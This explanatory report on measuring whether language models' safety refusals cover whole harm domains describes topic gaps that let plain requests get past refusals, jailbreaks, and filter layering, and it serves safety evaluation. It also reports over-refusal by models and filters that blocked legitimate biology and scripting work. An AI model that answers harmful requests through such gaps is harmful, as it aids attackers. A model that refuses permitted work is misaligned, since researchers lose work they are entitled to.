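# Testing whether a language model's safety refusals cover a whole domain, and choosing who tests them

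## What it means for refusals to cover a domain

A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out written tasks. Some people ask for dangerous things, such as help with a weapon or with emptying a stranger's bank account. Developers train their models to turn down such requests, and many also put filters around the model to block them. A refusal is an answer that withholds what the user asked for.

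Developers and outside testers usually describe refusals by domain, meaning a broad area of possible harm such as biology, cybersecurity or financial fraud. A figure such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful biology requests" is an average over the requests that someone thought to send, not a measure of biology as a whole. A domain holds many subtopics, each with its own refusal rate, and a model can refuse reliably in nearly all of them and answer freely in one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found that the four models that refused most reliably, out of 52 tested, all answered freely in the same subtopic of biology.

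### What counts as a refusal

Looking for phrases like "I can't help with that" is an unreliable way to identify refusals, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material anyway, or supply nothing useful without ever declining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore judged only whether a model's answer carried out the request. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly another 4%. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and no answer arrived.

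Marshall and colleagues apply the same principle more strictly. Their BioTIER is a set of 542 test prompts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and includes 398 requests that a model should refuse to the general public. A block by a filter counts as a refusal, as does an answer that offers generic or neighbouring information in place of the specific thing requested. An answer that supplies all or part of the substance is a failure, however many warnings surround it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies BioTIER to a newer model, defines a refusal in nearly the same words, as a response that either declines or substitutes "only general background or safer alternatives". The 4% of partial answers that Li and colleagues classed separately would count as failures under BioTIER.

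Judging refusals by their substance matters more than it used to. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions, which is based on whether the output is safe instead of a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent. A model trained this way may answer a dangerous question with a page of friendly, harmless text. If the page leaves out what the user wanted, it is a refusal even though it doesn't read like one.

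Under this definition, a wrong answer to a dangerous question counts against the model as much as a correct one. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on access to information, not as a measure of real help to an attacker.

### The model and the filter around it

Some refusals come from the trained model itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates how a developer might argue that its protections suffice. In its example, the developer trains an assistant to follow written principles that prohibit certain help. Other refusals come from separate programs, called filters or classifiers, that stand between the user and the model. In the same example, one classifier checks every request and rejects harmful ones, while another checks the request and answer together and can block the answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026),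 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this layering defence-in-depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others still hold.

From outside, it is hard to tell whether a classifier blocked a request or the model refused it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), written for Anthropic's customers, explains that both events return the same "refusal" signal. An extra label can show which classifier acted, but it is sometimes missing. Customers can also have a weaker model take over any request that the classifier blocks, and the weaker model may well answer it. A tester who leaves this option on and reads only the text will mistake the weaker model's answers for those of the model being tested.

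Developers rely on the two layers in very different proportions. LatchBio, a company that tested xAI's Grok 4.6 on disguised biological tasks, attributed nearly all of Grok's refusals to the model itself. The other systems it had tested relied overwhelmingly on outside blocks. The balance can also shift after release. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of its refusals came from filters at the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. By July 2026 almost all of them did, and the share of harmful prompts refused had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%.

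A published refusal rate may therefore describe only part of the system the public uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, gives results for the model without its surrounding safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for dangerous capabilities measured with the biology filters off. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but a filter may close a gap found in such a test before it reaches ordinary users. A good score for the complete system can also hide a model that would answer almost anything the filter missed.

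Suppose the model refuses 80% of requests in some subtopic and the filter catches 90% of the rest. Together they stop 98%. If the filter's rules leave out that subtopic, the figure is only 80%. Using both layers helps when each catches requests the other misses, but a subtopic that nobody at the company thought of may well be missing from both.

### Test coverage and refusal coverage

"Coverage" can describe either the testing or the model, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Test coverage is the share of a domain's subtopics that testers have tried with enough prompts. Refusal coverage is the share of the domain's subtopics in which the model refuses harmful requests at or above a stated rate.

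Suppose a domain has 20 subtopics and a required refusal rate of 95%. If a team tests all 20 and finds that the model reaches 95% in only five, test coverage is 100% but refusal coverage is 25%. DeepSeek-V3.1 shows a similar gap in biology. BioTIER has prompts for every theme on its own list, and the model refused 5.6% of the harmful prompts.

Suppose another team tests five of the 20 subtopics on a model that would pass in all of them. Refusal coverage is 100% and test coverage is 25%, but the team can't know the first number. From five passes, it can conclude only that refusal coverage is between 25% and 100%, because counting the 15 untested subtopics as passes would be a guess.

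Even complete testing can mislead if the results go into a single average. Let the model refuse 98% of harmful requests in 19 equally weighted subtopics and 17% in the remaining one:

(19 × 98% + 1 × 17%) ÷ 20 = 93.95%, or about 94%.

A model that refuses 94% of requests in every subtopic has the same average as the uneven model. But in the uneven model's weak subtopic, the uneven model helps with about five requests in six, while the even model helps with about one in seventeen. Which model has higher refusal coverage depends on the refusal rate required for a subtopic to count as covered. The uneven model covers 19 of 20 subtopics at a threshold of either 90% or 95%, while the even model covers all 20 at 90% and none at 95%. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, and the list of refusal rates by subtopic is more useful than either the coverage figure or the average.

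If the bad subtopic gets fewer prompts than the others, the average hides the gap even more than it does with equal weighting. Suppose the testers send 100 prompts in each of the 19 good subtopics and only 12 in the bad one, where the model refuses two. Overall, the model then refuses 1,864 of the 1,912 prompts, or 97.5%. Such thin sampling is likely in a subtopic that the testers hardly thought about.

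### Topic gaps and jailbreaks

A topic gap is a subtopic, or a narrower type of request within one, where the model answers plainly worded requests that it should refuse. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training", which presupposes that the model would otherwise refuse. When a model answers a disguised request, a tester can usually tell which of the two they have found by making the same request in plain words. If the model still answers, they have found a topic gap, and if it refuses, a jailbreak.

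Anyone can get past a model's refusals through a topic gap, even without knowing that they are doing anything unusual. Topic gaps also need a different repair from jailbreaks. Developers counter jailbreaks with what Bengio and colleagues describe as adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. To repair a topic gap, somebody must first notice the topic and decide that the model should refuse it, before the developer can extend the training or the filter's rules to cover it.

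Good results on coverage don't imply good results on jailbreak resistance, or vice versa. Marshall and colleagues left out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, and they warn that a model with a high score could still be vulnerable to all three. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra spans biology, violence and cybersecurity, but strong resistance to those prompts is little evidence about a subtopic in which the model never refused in the first place.

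The distinction between jailbreaks and topic gaps isn't always clear. Bengio and colleagues list requests in less common languages among jailbreaking strategies, but a native speaker who asks a plain question in Swahili isn't trying to jailbreak the model. The distinction does work for most requests in a single language, and topic gaps are the subject from here on.

### Over-refusal

A model that refused everything would have perfect refusal coverage but would be useless, because it would also refuse requests that deserve an answer. This is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programming question about stopping a program, which a model may refuse because of the words "kill" and "python". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the problem to training on harmful requests paired with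 refusals, which teaches the model to treat the harmless wording in those requests, as well as the harmful part, as a cue to refuse.

Filters over-refuse as well, sometimes by design. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a firm that tests models on economically useful work, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. An update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers still couldn't use the model for their work. Dangerous and valuable requests in these fields can look the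 same. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Averages can hide over-refusal as well as gaps. In the system card for the same model, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about user wellbeing, bias and its general usage policy. Those results were accurate, but the model could still refuse a biology student's harmless questions.

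BioTIER includes 144 harmless prompts to test how much over-refusal a developer must accept in exchange for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the harmful prompts, more than any other model, and answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, fewer than any other. Its mistakes on the harmless prompts clustered in subjects close to the dangerous ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the harmful prompts rose 28 percentage points, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that under-refusal and over-refusal do not trade off one for one. That seems right, so a refusal rate should be reported with the answer rate on harmless requests, preferably from the same subtopics, to show whether a developer fixed a gap or made the model refuse the whole subject.

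### The people who test

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that deliberately looks for a system's failures. An expert panel is a group of testers chosen for their knowledge of the domain, such as virologists, clinicians or fraud investigators. The 15 specialists with doctorates who wrote BioTIER's prompts had this kind of knowledge. A generalist red team has no special knowledge of the domain. It may include crowdworkers, members of the public or people who specialise in attacking AI systems.

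"Experts tested the model" can mean that the testers were experts in the subject or in attacking AI systems. A virologist, for example, knows which procedures are dangerous, what a competent person would need to ask, and whether an answer contains working detail or only sounds as if it does. A specialist in attacking AI systems knows how models react to pressure and disguised requests, but may be unable to tell whether the resulting recipe would work.

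The red team in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* mostly needs skill at evading safeguards. Its members receive harmful requests, try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them, and record how long that took. This works well for measuring how strong an existing refusal is, but it is unlikely to reveal that a whole subtopic is missing from the list of requests.

Domain knowledge seems the natural qualification for finding topic gaps, because there is no refusal to get past and the hard part is knowing what to ask. But this is inferred from the nature of the problem, and red teams without domain knowledge have found many failures. A large and varied group of outsiders may also ask questions that a specialist would never think of, because the specialist knows which questions are sensible.

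## Dividing the domain into subtopics

Test coverage and refusal coverage are both shares of a list of subtopics, so a team has to write that list before it can calculate either. The list, called a taxonomy, usually divides broad headings into narrower ones. A team that leaves a subtopic off its taxonomy can report 100% test coverage without sending any prompts about that subtopic.

### Building the list

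Testers first set the boundary of the domain by writing down which harms concern them and what the model should refuse, preferably starting from the developer's own policy. They then collect candidate subtopics from as many sources as they can, merge the ones that overlap, and split any that are too broad for one refusal rate to describe. A language model can help draft the list of subtopics. *MCBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several media, includes the instructions its researchers gave a model for this task: list every subcategory, arrange them in a hierarchy, define the boundaries between neighbours, look for edge cases, and note where context would move a request from one category to another.

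Each subtopic also needs a definition, or two people will file the same prompt under different subtopics. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, DiagSafe, in which every label has a definition, the principles behind it, and lists of violating and permitted behaviour. Testers can also use the list of permitted behaviour to choose harmless requests when they check for over-refusal.

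The next step is to test the list on existing prompts. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort prompts from earlier datasets into their draft classes. Four of the researchers then reviewed the prompts that GPT-4 put under "Others" and decided whether to add a class or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. This is a sensible stopping point, but it shows only that the classes fit the prompts the researchers already had.

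Finally, the team should freeze the list before testing, so that no one can improve the coverage figure afterwards by merging a subtopic that failed into one that passed. It should also record what it deliberately left out. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for example, borrows the hazard categories of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, and explains why it drops three of the twelve and makes hacking a separate category.

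### Where the subtopics come from

The quickest way to start is to merge the categories of existing datasets. Xie and colleagues did this with ten datasets, splitting vague categories such as "Illegal Activities" into narrower classes, including fraud and animal-related crimes. They ended with 44 classes in four groups. The earlier datasets covered these classes unevenly, with more than three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm, so the team wrote new prompts until every class had ten. *PsychoSafe* (2026) also merged existing datasets, which contained 54,109 prompts in total, using the most specific labels available. However, a subtopic missing from all the source datasets will probably be missing from the merged list as well.

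Laws and company policies are another source. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on eight government regulatory frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Its taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Every category can be traced to a document, which helps justify including it. But regulators have other concerns besides refusals. One of the 45 categories, automated decision-making, includes prompts such as a request to decide whether a bank customer should get a loan, which a model might reasonably answer with a warning. Laws also differ between countries. Xie and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which can be a crime in Germany but is often protected in the United States.

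BioTIER started from expert analysis of what someone would need to know or obtain to cause harm. Marshall and colleagues developed its taxonomy with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The taxonomy has three top-level sets, divided by risk: narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe (17 themes), research with both valuable and dangerous uses (12 themes), and biology that a model should always discuss (24 themes). Each theme has written categories for particular mechanisms, methods or areas of knowledge. Some themes are hardly biology and would be missing from a list based on the chapters of a biology textbook, such as getting around export controls and writing laboratory safety documents that could help someone obtain restricted materials.

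| Taxonomy | Starting point | Levels, broadest first | Average prompts per class at the finest level counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues) | Ten existing datasets | 4, 44 | 10 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 (Zeng and colleagues) | Laws and company policies | 4, 16, 45, 314 | 18 |
| DiagSafe (Li, Huang and colleagues) | Public safety standards, laws and policies | 11, 34, 84 | 42 |
| BioTIER, harmful requests only (Marshall and colleagues) | Expert threat analysis | 2 sets, 29 themes | 14 |

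The averages for AIR-Bench and DiagSafe include reworded versions of the same requests, so they overstate the number of distinct requests per class. The SORRY-Bench average excludes reworded versions.

The designs of SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench, both from 2024, are now mostly of historical interest, but people still use the prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, for example, holds out AIR-Bench as unseen questions for validation. AILuminate is in current use for general safety ratings, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports its grades for several frontier models. Parts of HELM Safety, another current suite, have become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of the suite's four datasets on harmful requests. DiagSafe is the newest example of deriving subtopics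 from laws and policies. Its builders took 204 provisions from public documents in several jurisdictions, had a language model merge them into labels, and had safety experts correct the draft.

A category in one of these lists may not cover everything a tester would expect from its name. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected the safety claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for three broad areas, including violence and self-harm. They judged that 29 of the claims could be tested by sending prompts. SORRY-Bench has prompts in all three areas, but they were relevant to only 17 of those 29 claims.

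Expert threat analysis looks like the best starting point for covering a single domain in depth, because the general taxonomies don't divide individual domains finely enough. SORRY-Bench, for example, has one class for all fraud. The merged datasets and the legal texts can then help check for subtopics the experts left out.

### Checking coverage after the first round

Prompts can be spread unevenly across even a good taxonomy, because people write more about what they know and some themes are easier to write for. BioTIER therefore planned for a second round of writing.

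In the first round, the specialists wrote prompts and had experts review them three times. Marshall and colleagues then counted the prompts by theme and by kind of biological agent, such as viruses, bacteria, toxins or fungi. A "general" group held prompts that named no agent, so that a model couldn't pass just by detecting dangerous names. The team also looked at the prompts' directness, length and tone, and whether they asked for a method, an explanation or help with a problem.

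Because some of these features are hard to count by hand, language models scored every approved prompt on five-level scales for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied. They did this three times, and the team averaged the scores and sorted them into low, medium and high. Wherever the analysis showed a gap, the specialists wrote more prompts to fill it, and those went through the same review and analysis.

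The final counts are still uneven, ranging from 5 to 32 prompts per harmful theme. If the model answers one more prompt instead of refusing, the refusal rate falls by 20 percentage points in a theme with five prompts and by about three in a theme with 32. The check ensured that every theme was represented, but not that each had enough prompts to measure it well.

### How fine to make the subtopics

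Coarse classes hide gaps in coverage. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety dataset with 839 entries about drugs, only one of which mentioned fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths. That dataset looks thorough if the taxonomy has a single class for drugs. Zeng and colleagues saw the same problem in models' answers. Models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category, but many refused it much less consistently for some targeted groups than for others.

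Finer classes require more prompts. At ten prompts per class, SORRY-Bench's 44 classes would need 440 prompts and AIR-Bench's 314 would need 3,140. When experts have to write the prompts and check the answers, the larger test may be too much work to run.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) makes the strongest case for very fine classes. HaloGuard is a filter for users' requests, and its developers trained it on prompts written by other models. The report argues that a model told simply to "write fraudulent requests" will keep producing a few typical examples, and the filter will learn only those. Asking for each narrow class separately forces the model to cover the rest, so how finely the taxonomy is divided limits what the filter can learn to catch. HaloGuard's taxonomy divides 29 harmful policies into 2,416 subcategories. Narrow classes also let developers pair each harmful request with a harmless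 one on the same topic. For example, a request about committing arson is paired with a question about how investigators recognise it.

This argument applies to training data that a model generates from a list. A filter trained on real users' messages could learn about topics that nobody had listed. When the data does come from a list, and the testers use the developer's own taxonomy, any subtopic missing from the training will also be missing from the test, so the results will look excellent even though the model was never trained or tested on that subtopic.

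The report also names three risks of fine-grained classes: too few examples in each class, inconsistent boundaries between neighbouring classes, and more mislabelled examples. HaloGuard's developers can address the first by generating more prompts for classes that have too few, but a panel of fraud investigators can't do that as easily.

Using two levels is a reasonable compromise. Testers calculate a refusal rate for each subtopic and spread its prompts over narrower types of request. If the model fails on one type much more often than on the others, they make that type its own subtopic and write more prompts for it. Marshall and colleagues plan something similar for BioTIER, expanding any theme that shows a gap into a fuller test. Splitting a subtopic early is worthwhile if its parts call for different expertise, or if the developer's rules probably treat them differently. There is little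 point in splitting it so finely that experts disagree about where a prompt belongs.

### An invented example: financial fraud

The following example and all its results in later sections are invented. A team wants to know whether a model's refusals cover financial fraud. It interviews investigators, checks their suggestions against fraud laws and existing datasets, and settles on ten subtopics with four narrower types of request in each.

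| Subtopic | Narrower types of request |
|---|---|
| Account takeover | Fake bank alerts; stolen logins; hijacked phone numbers; impersonating a customer to call-centre staff |
| Payment card fraud | Stolen card details; cloned cards; false refund disputes; drained gift cards |
| Investment fraud | Ponzi schemes; fake trading platforms; misleading share tips; false prospectuses |
| Romance scams | Invented profiles; scripts for gaining trust; false emergencies; requests for travel money |
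| Business payment fraud | Fake invoices; changed supplier bank details; impersonated executives; diverted wages |
| Loan and mortgage fraud | Forged payslips; inflated valuations; hidden debts; loans in another person's name |
| Insurance fraud | Staged accidents; inflated losses; false injuries; backdated policies |
| Tax and benefit fraud | False refunds; hidden income; invented dependants; claims in a dead person's name |
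| Charity fraud | Fake disaster appeals; invented illnesses; lookalike charities; diverted donations |
| Money laundering | Recruiting people to move money; shell companies; disguised cash; false trade documents |

Some of the boundaries are matters of choice. Strictly speaking, money laundering comes after a fraud, but the investigators included it because the same people ask about both. A fake email from a company's chief executive could be account takeover or business payment fraud. The team classifies requests by whose money is at risk, so an email meant to make an accounts department pay a false bill counts as business payment fraud. The definitions also specify what the model should still answer, such as a pensioner's question about how to recognise a romance scam.

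For comparison, Ugarte and colleagues use 14 categories, one of which combines financial crime, property crime and theft. All ten of these subtopics would fit in that one category.

### Crossing subtopics with other features

A model may refuse to explain a scheme but agree to write the letter that the scheme needs, or refuse a request in English but answer it in Hindi. Testers can look for such differences by trying each subtopic in several forms. HaloGuard's taxonomy does this for training, crossing its subcategories with the shape of the request, the depth of information and the format of the content.

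Stewart and colleagues provide some evidence that the type of request deserves this attention. They took the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, hid a fifth of the results, and tried to predict them from the rest. Their prediction error was 0.322 when they gave each model a single overall tendency to refuse. It fell to 0.255 with separate tendencies for seven topics, and to 0.258 with separate tendencies for three types of request: direct requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The type of request therefore predicted the results almost as well as the topic did, though the comparison is imperfect because copyright is both a topic and a type of request.

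Crossing features multiplies the number of combinations. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) study attacks that hide instructions in documents an AI system reads, and describe each attack by nine yes-or-no features. Because that makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations, they counted pairs of features instead. Nine features form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of yes and no, for a total of 144. Nine existing benchmarks together missed 19 of the 144, or 13%. The misses were concentrated among the less common values of the features.

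Covering every pair of feature values takes fewer tests than covering every full combination. Three yes-or-no features have eight full combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs: yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-yes. For any two features, these tests include all four yes-or-no combinations.

Six tests are enough to cover every combination of "yes" and "no" for any two of nine features. Test 1 sets every feature to "yes", which covers the case where both are "yes". Each feature is also "yes" in exactly two of the other five tests, with a different pair of tests for each feature. Five tests give ten possible pairs, so nine features fit. Because any two features have different pairs, each is "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Their pairs include at most four of the five tests, so both features are "no" in at least one.

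In the invented fraud example, the team combines its 40 narrower types of fraud with four forms of request (explain a scheme, write a document, plan the steps, fix an attempt that failed) and three languages. Testing every combination takes 40 × 4 × 3 = 480 prompts. If the team instead tries every type in every form once and rotates through the languages, 160 prompts can cover every pairing of type with form, type with language, and form with language.

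Pairwise testing has two limits. First, a model might fail only when three features coincide, such as a false injury claim written as a letter in Hindi, and a pairwise plan may never include that combination. Ugarte and colleagues allow for covering every set of three features when testers have the resources. Second, one prompt per pair shows only that the pair was tested. Models give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions, so one refusal is weak evidence of how often the model refuses.

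### Subtopics that nobody thought of

The main objection to using a taxonomy is that it contains only what the team thought of. If no one on the team has heard of a type of fraud, nobody will write prompts for it, and the omission won't lower the coverage figure.

The objection is largely right. When Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier benchmarks with their own 45 categories, HarmBench covered 26% of them, HEx-PHI 51% and SALAD-Bench 71%. SALAD-Bench had merged eight earlier benchmarks and still left out 13 of the categories. All three benchmarks lacked unfair market practices and non-consensual nudity, neither of which is obscure. Zeng and colleagues could find these omissions only because they had another list to compare with, and their list must have omissions too.

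A taxonomy can still reveal subtopics that the developers missed, even if the testers missed others. The theme that the best models answered freely in BioTIER was on the experts' list from the start, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

One partial remedy is an "other" class. AIR-Bench has a category for other unlawful activities, and HaloGuard has a general policy for harm that fits nowhere else. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* left nine prompts uncategorised because putting them in a class would have been misleading. An "other" class is most useful for finding missing subtopics, since several similar prompts in it probably deserve a subtopic of their own. Its refusal rate means little because its prompts don't share a subject, and it catches only requests that somebody has already written.

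Outside reviewers can add subtopics that the team would miss. BioTIER's partners came from several institutions, and DiagSafe used documents from several countries to avoid copying one company's blind spots. Reviewers should probably list their own subtopics before seeing the draft, because people who see a list first tend to correct what is on it rather than add what is missing. Reviewers with the same training may still leave out the same things. Similarly, Marshall and colleagues warn that if the whole industry adopts the same approach, everyone may share its blind spots.

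Open search means looking for harms without starting from the list. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) built its taxonomy of failures in AI coding assistants from 185 research papers, then sorted 547 problems that users had reported on GitHub. As they sorted, the annotators created labels for anything new. A fraud team could do the same with court judgments, consumer complaints and police warnings. Ugarte and colleagues gave their prompt generator access to the web so that its requests would reflect recent events, which helps with harms too new to be in any dataset. However, search finds only harms that someone has noticed and described, so it may miss frauds that nobody has reported yet.

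## Writing the prompts and scoring the answers

A refusal rate depends on how testers ask as well as on what they ask about. Suppose a team writes short, blunt questions about one subtopic and long, polite, technical ones about another, and the model refuses 95% of the first set and 60% of the second. The model's refusals may cover the second subtopic less well, or the model may refuse less often when people sound like professionals. To tell which, the team needs prompts that match in length, tone, detail and directness across both subtopics.

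### Keeping the prompts alike

Rewording a request can change whether a model answers it safely. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) presented 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to five models. The average rate of unsafe answers changed little between forms, and no form was the most dangerous for every model. But 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other.

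Chance doesn't seem to explain these flips. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, at the lowest randomness setting, and none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe. The five models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Flips like these will mostly cancel out in a subtopic with a hundred varied prompts, but if there are only five prompts, two flips can look like a gap. Zhou and colleagues found that harmless requests flip too, with 6% to 18% of the harmless prompts a model answered in their original form being refused in some other form. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a dataset for detecting this, made of clusters of harmless paraphrases in which a model may accept one phrasing and refuse another.

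The usual remedy is matched prompts, which differ in only one feature. The instructions in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) say that both questions in a pair must be minimal edits of one template, with the same action, object and sentence type and a similar length. Only the reason for refusing may change. A team comparing subtopics has to change the object but can keep nearly everything else the same. For example, it might write a two-sentence request for a step-by-step plan, giving no reason for asking, and fill in each subtopic in turn.

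A template that sounds natural in one subtopic may sound odd in another. And if a model has learned to refuse the template's wording itself, it will refuse in every subtopic, which hides the differences the team is looking for. The team would probably do best to write two sets of prompts, a matched set for comparing subtopics and a looser set in the words real users would choose. Feature ratings like BioTIER's also help once the answers are in, because testers can limit their comparison of refusal rates to prompts with similar scores for detail and directness.

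### RefusalBench

The prompts' level of danger also needs to match across subtopics, since a model should refuse more often where the testers happened to ask for worse things. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how much danger affects refusals by holding the task fixed and changing only the biological risk.

Their benchmark has 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins by computer, in 47 bundles of three. Each bundle sets one task for three different proteins:

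- The benign version concerns a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached.
- The borderline version concerns a protein from a high-priority pathogen or from an organism that laboratories handle at the second-highest safety level.
- The dual-use version concerns a toxin, or a protein from an organism that the US government restricts or that laboratories handle at the highest safety level.

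The bundles cover eight subdomains. One of them, writing scripts for biological data, is a control in which a well-calibrated model should hardly ever refuse. A separate set of 15 prompts contains plainly harmful requests with no defensive or medical purpose, which every model should refuse. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, with the same short system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message).

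On the same prompts, refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The 15 harmful prompts help to interpret the low scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.8% of the main prompts but 96% of the harmful ones, so it can refuse, but its criteria for refusing excluded most of the main prompts. Llama, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of 75 attempts at the harmful prompts.

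Refusals didn't always rise with risk. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts, 51.9% of the borderline ones and 87.7% of the dual-use ones, a pattern that its overall refusal rate of 65.8% doesn't show. The dip came from four subdomains concerned with design, where it refused requests about dangerous pathogens less often than the same requests about human proteins. The prompts in each bundle asked for the same task, so harder requests in the benign versions can't explain the dip.

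Models refused many of the scripting prompts, which were meant to be a control. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of them, compared with 57% of the prompts about predicting a protein's structure. The four Claude models together refused 27% of the scripting prompts even when the protein was human. The benchmark's designers knew the field well and still guessed wrong about where models would refuse, which is a good reason to test subtopics that seem safe.

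RefusalBench is a limited model for coverage testing because it matches prompts across levels of risk within a task, while a coverage team needs to match them across subtopics. The Claude models refused 10.1% of benign structure-prediction prompts and 83.6% of benign enzyme-design prompts. Because the prompts weren't matched across these tasks, differences in wording could explain some of the gap, though it is probably too large for wording to explain all of it.

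The prompts within a bundle also differ in more than their level of risk. Their lengths didn't differ significantly between risk levels, but in a sample bundle, the benign version asks the model to specify a protocol, while the dual-use version asks it to outline a methodology. The two name different software, and the dual-use version describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent". A model could refuse because of that description without recognising the protein.

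The system prompt needs to stay fixed too. On a subset of 36 prompts, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate was 0% under three neutral or encouraging conditions, one of which had no system prompt, and 86.7% when the system prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate changed by less than six percentage points across the same conditions.

### Youden's J

Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, accounts for over-refusal by subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones has

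J = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses harmful and benign prompts equally often scores 0, whether it refuses all of them or none. The score is negative if the model refuses benign prompts more often than harmful ones.

Weidener and colleagues calculated J from the dual-use and benign prompts, leaving out the borderline ones. The ranking changes a great deal:

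| Model | Refusal rate, all main prompts | Benign | Dual-use | J | Refusal rate, 15 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 10.7% |
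| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |

Kimi K2.6 ranks first of the 19 models by refusal rate but thirteenth by J, while Grok 4.20 ranks first by J and seventh by refusal rate. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the refusal rate rose by 16 points and J fell by about two thirds. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so the rise came from 4.7 refusing far more benign ones, which lowers J.

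These scores depend heavily on which prompts count as "harmful". The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them. Replacing them with the 15 plainly harmful prompts raises Gemini's J from 0.13 to 0.92 and lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.38 to 0.06. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version as the harder test, since a model has to tell apart requests that look the same. The plainly harmful prompts are more relevant to topic gaps because they are closer to the requests that the developer's own policy forbids. But 15 prompts spread over eight subdomains are too few to show a gap in any one subdomain, and they have no benign twins, so their wording may account for part of the score.

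J also gives equal weight to missing harmful requests and refusing benign ones, so it can't replace the two rates it is calculated from. A model that refuses 100% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones has the same J as a model that refuses 72% and 2%, but only the second has a gap in its refusals that someone could exploit.

### How much help counts as help

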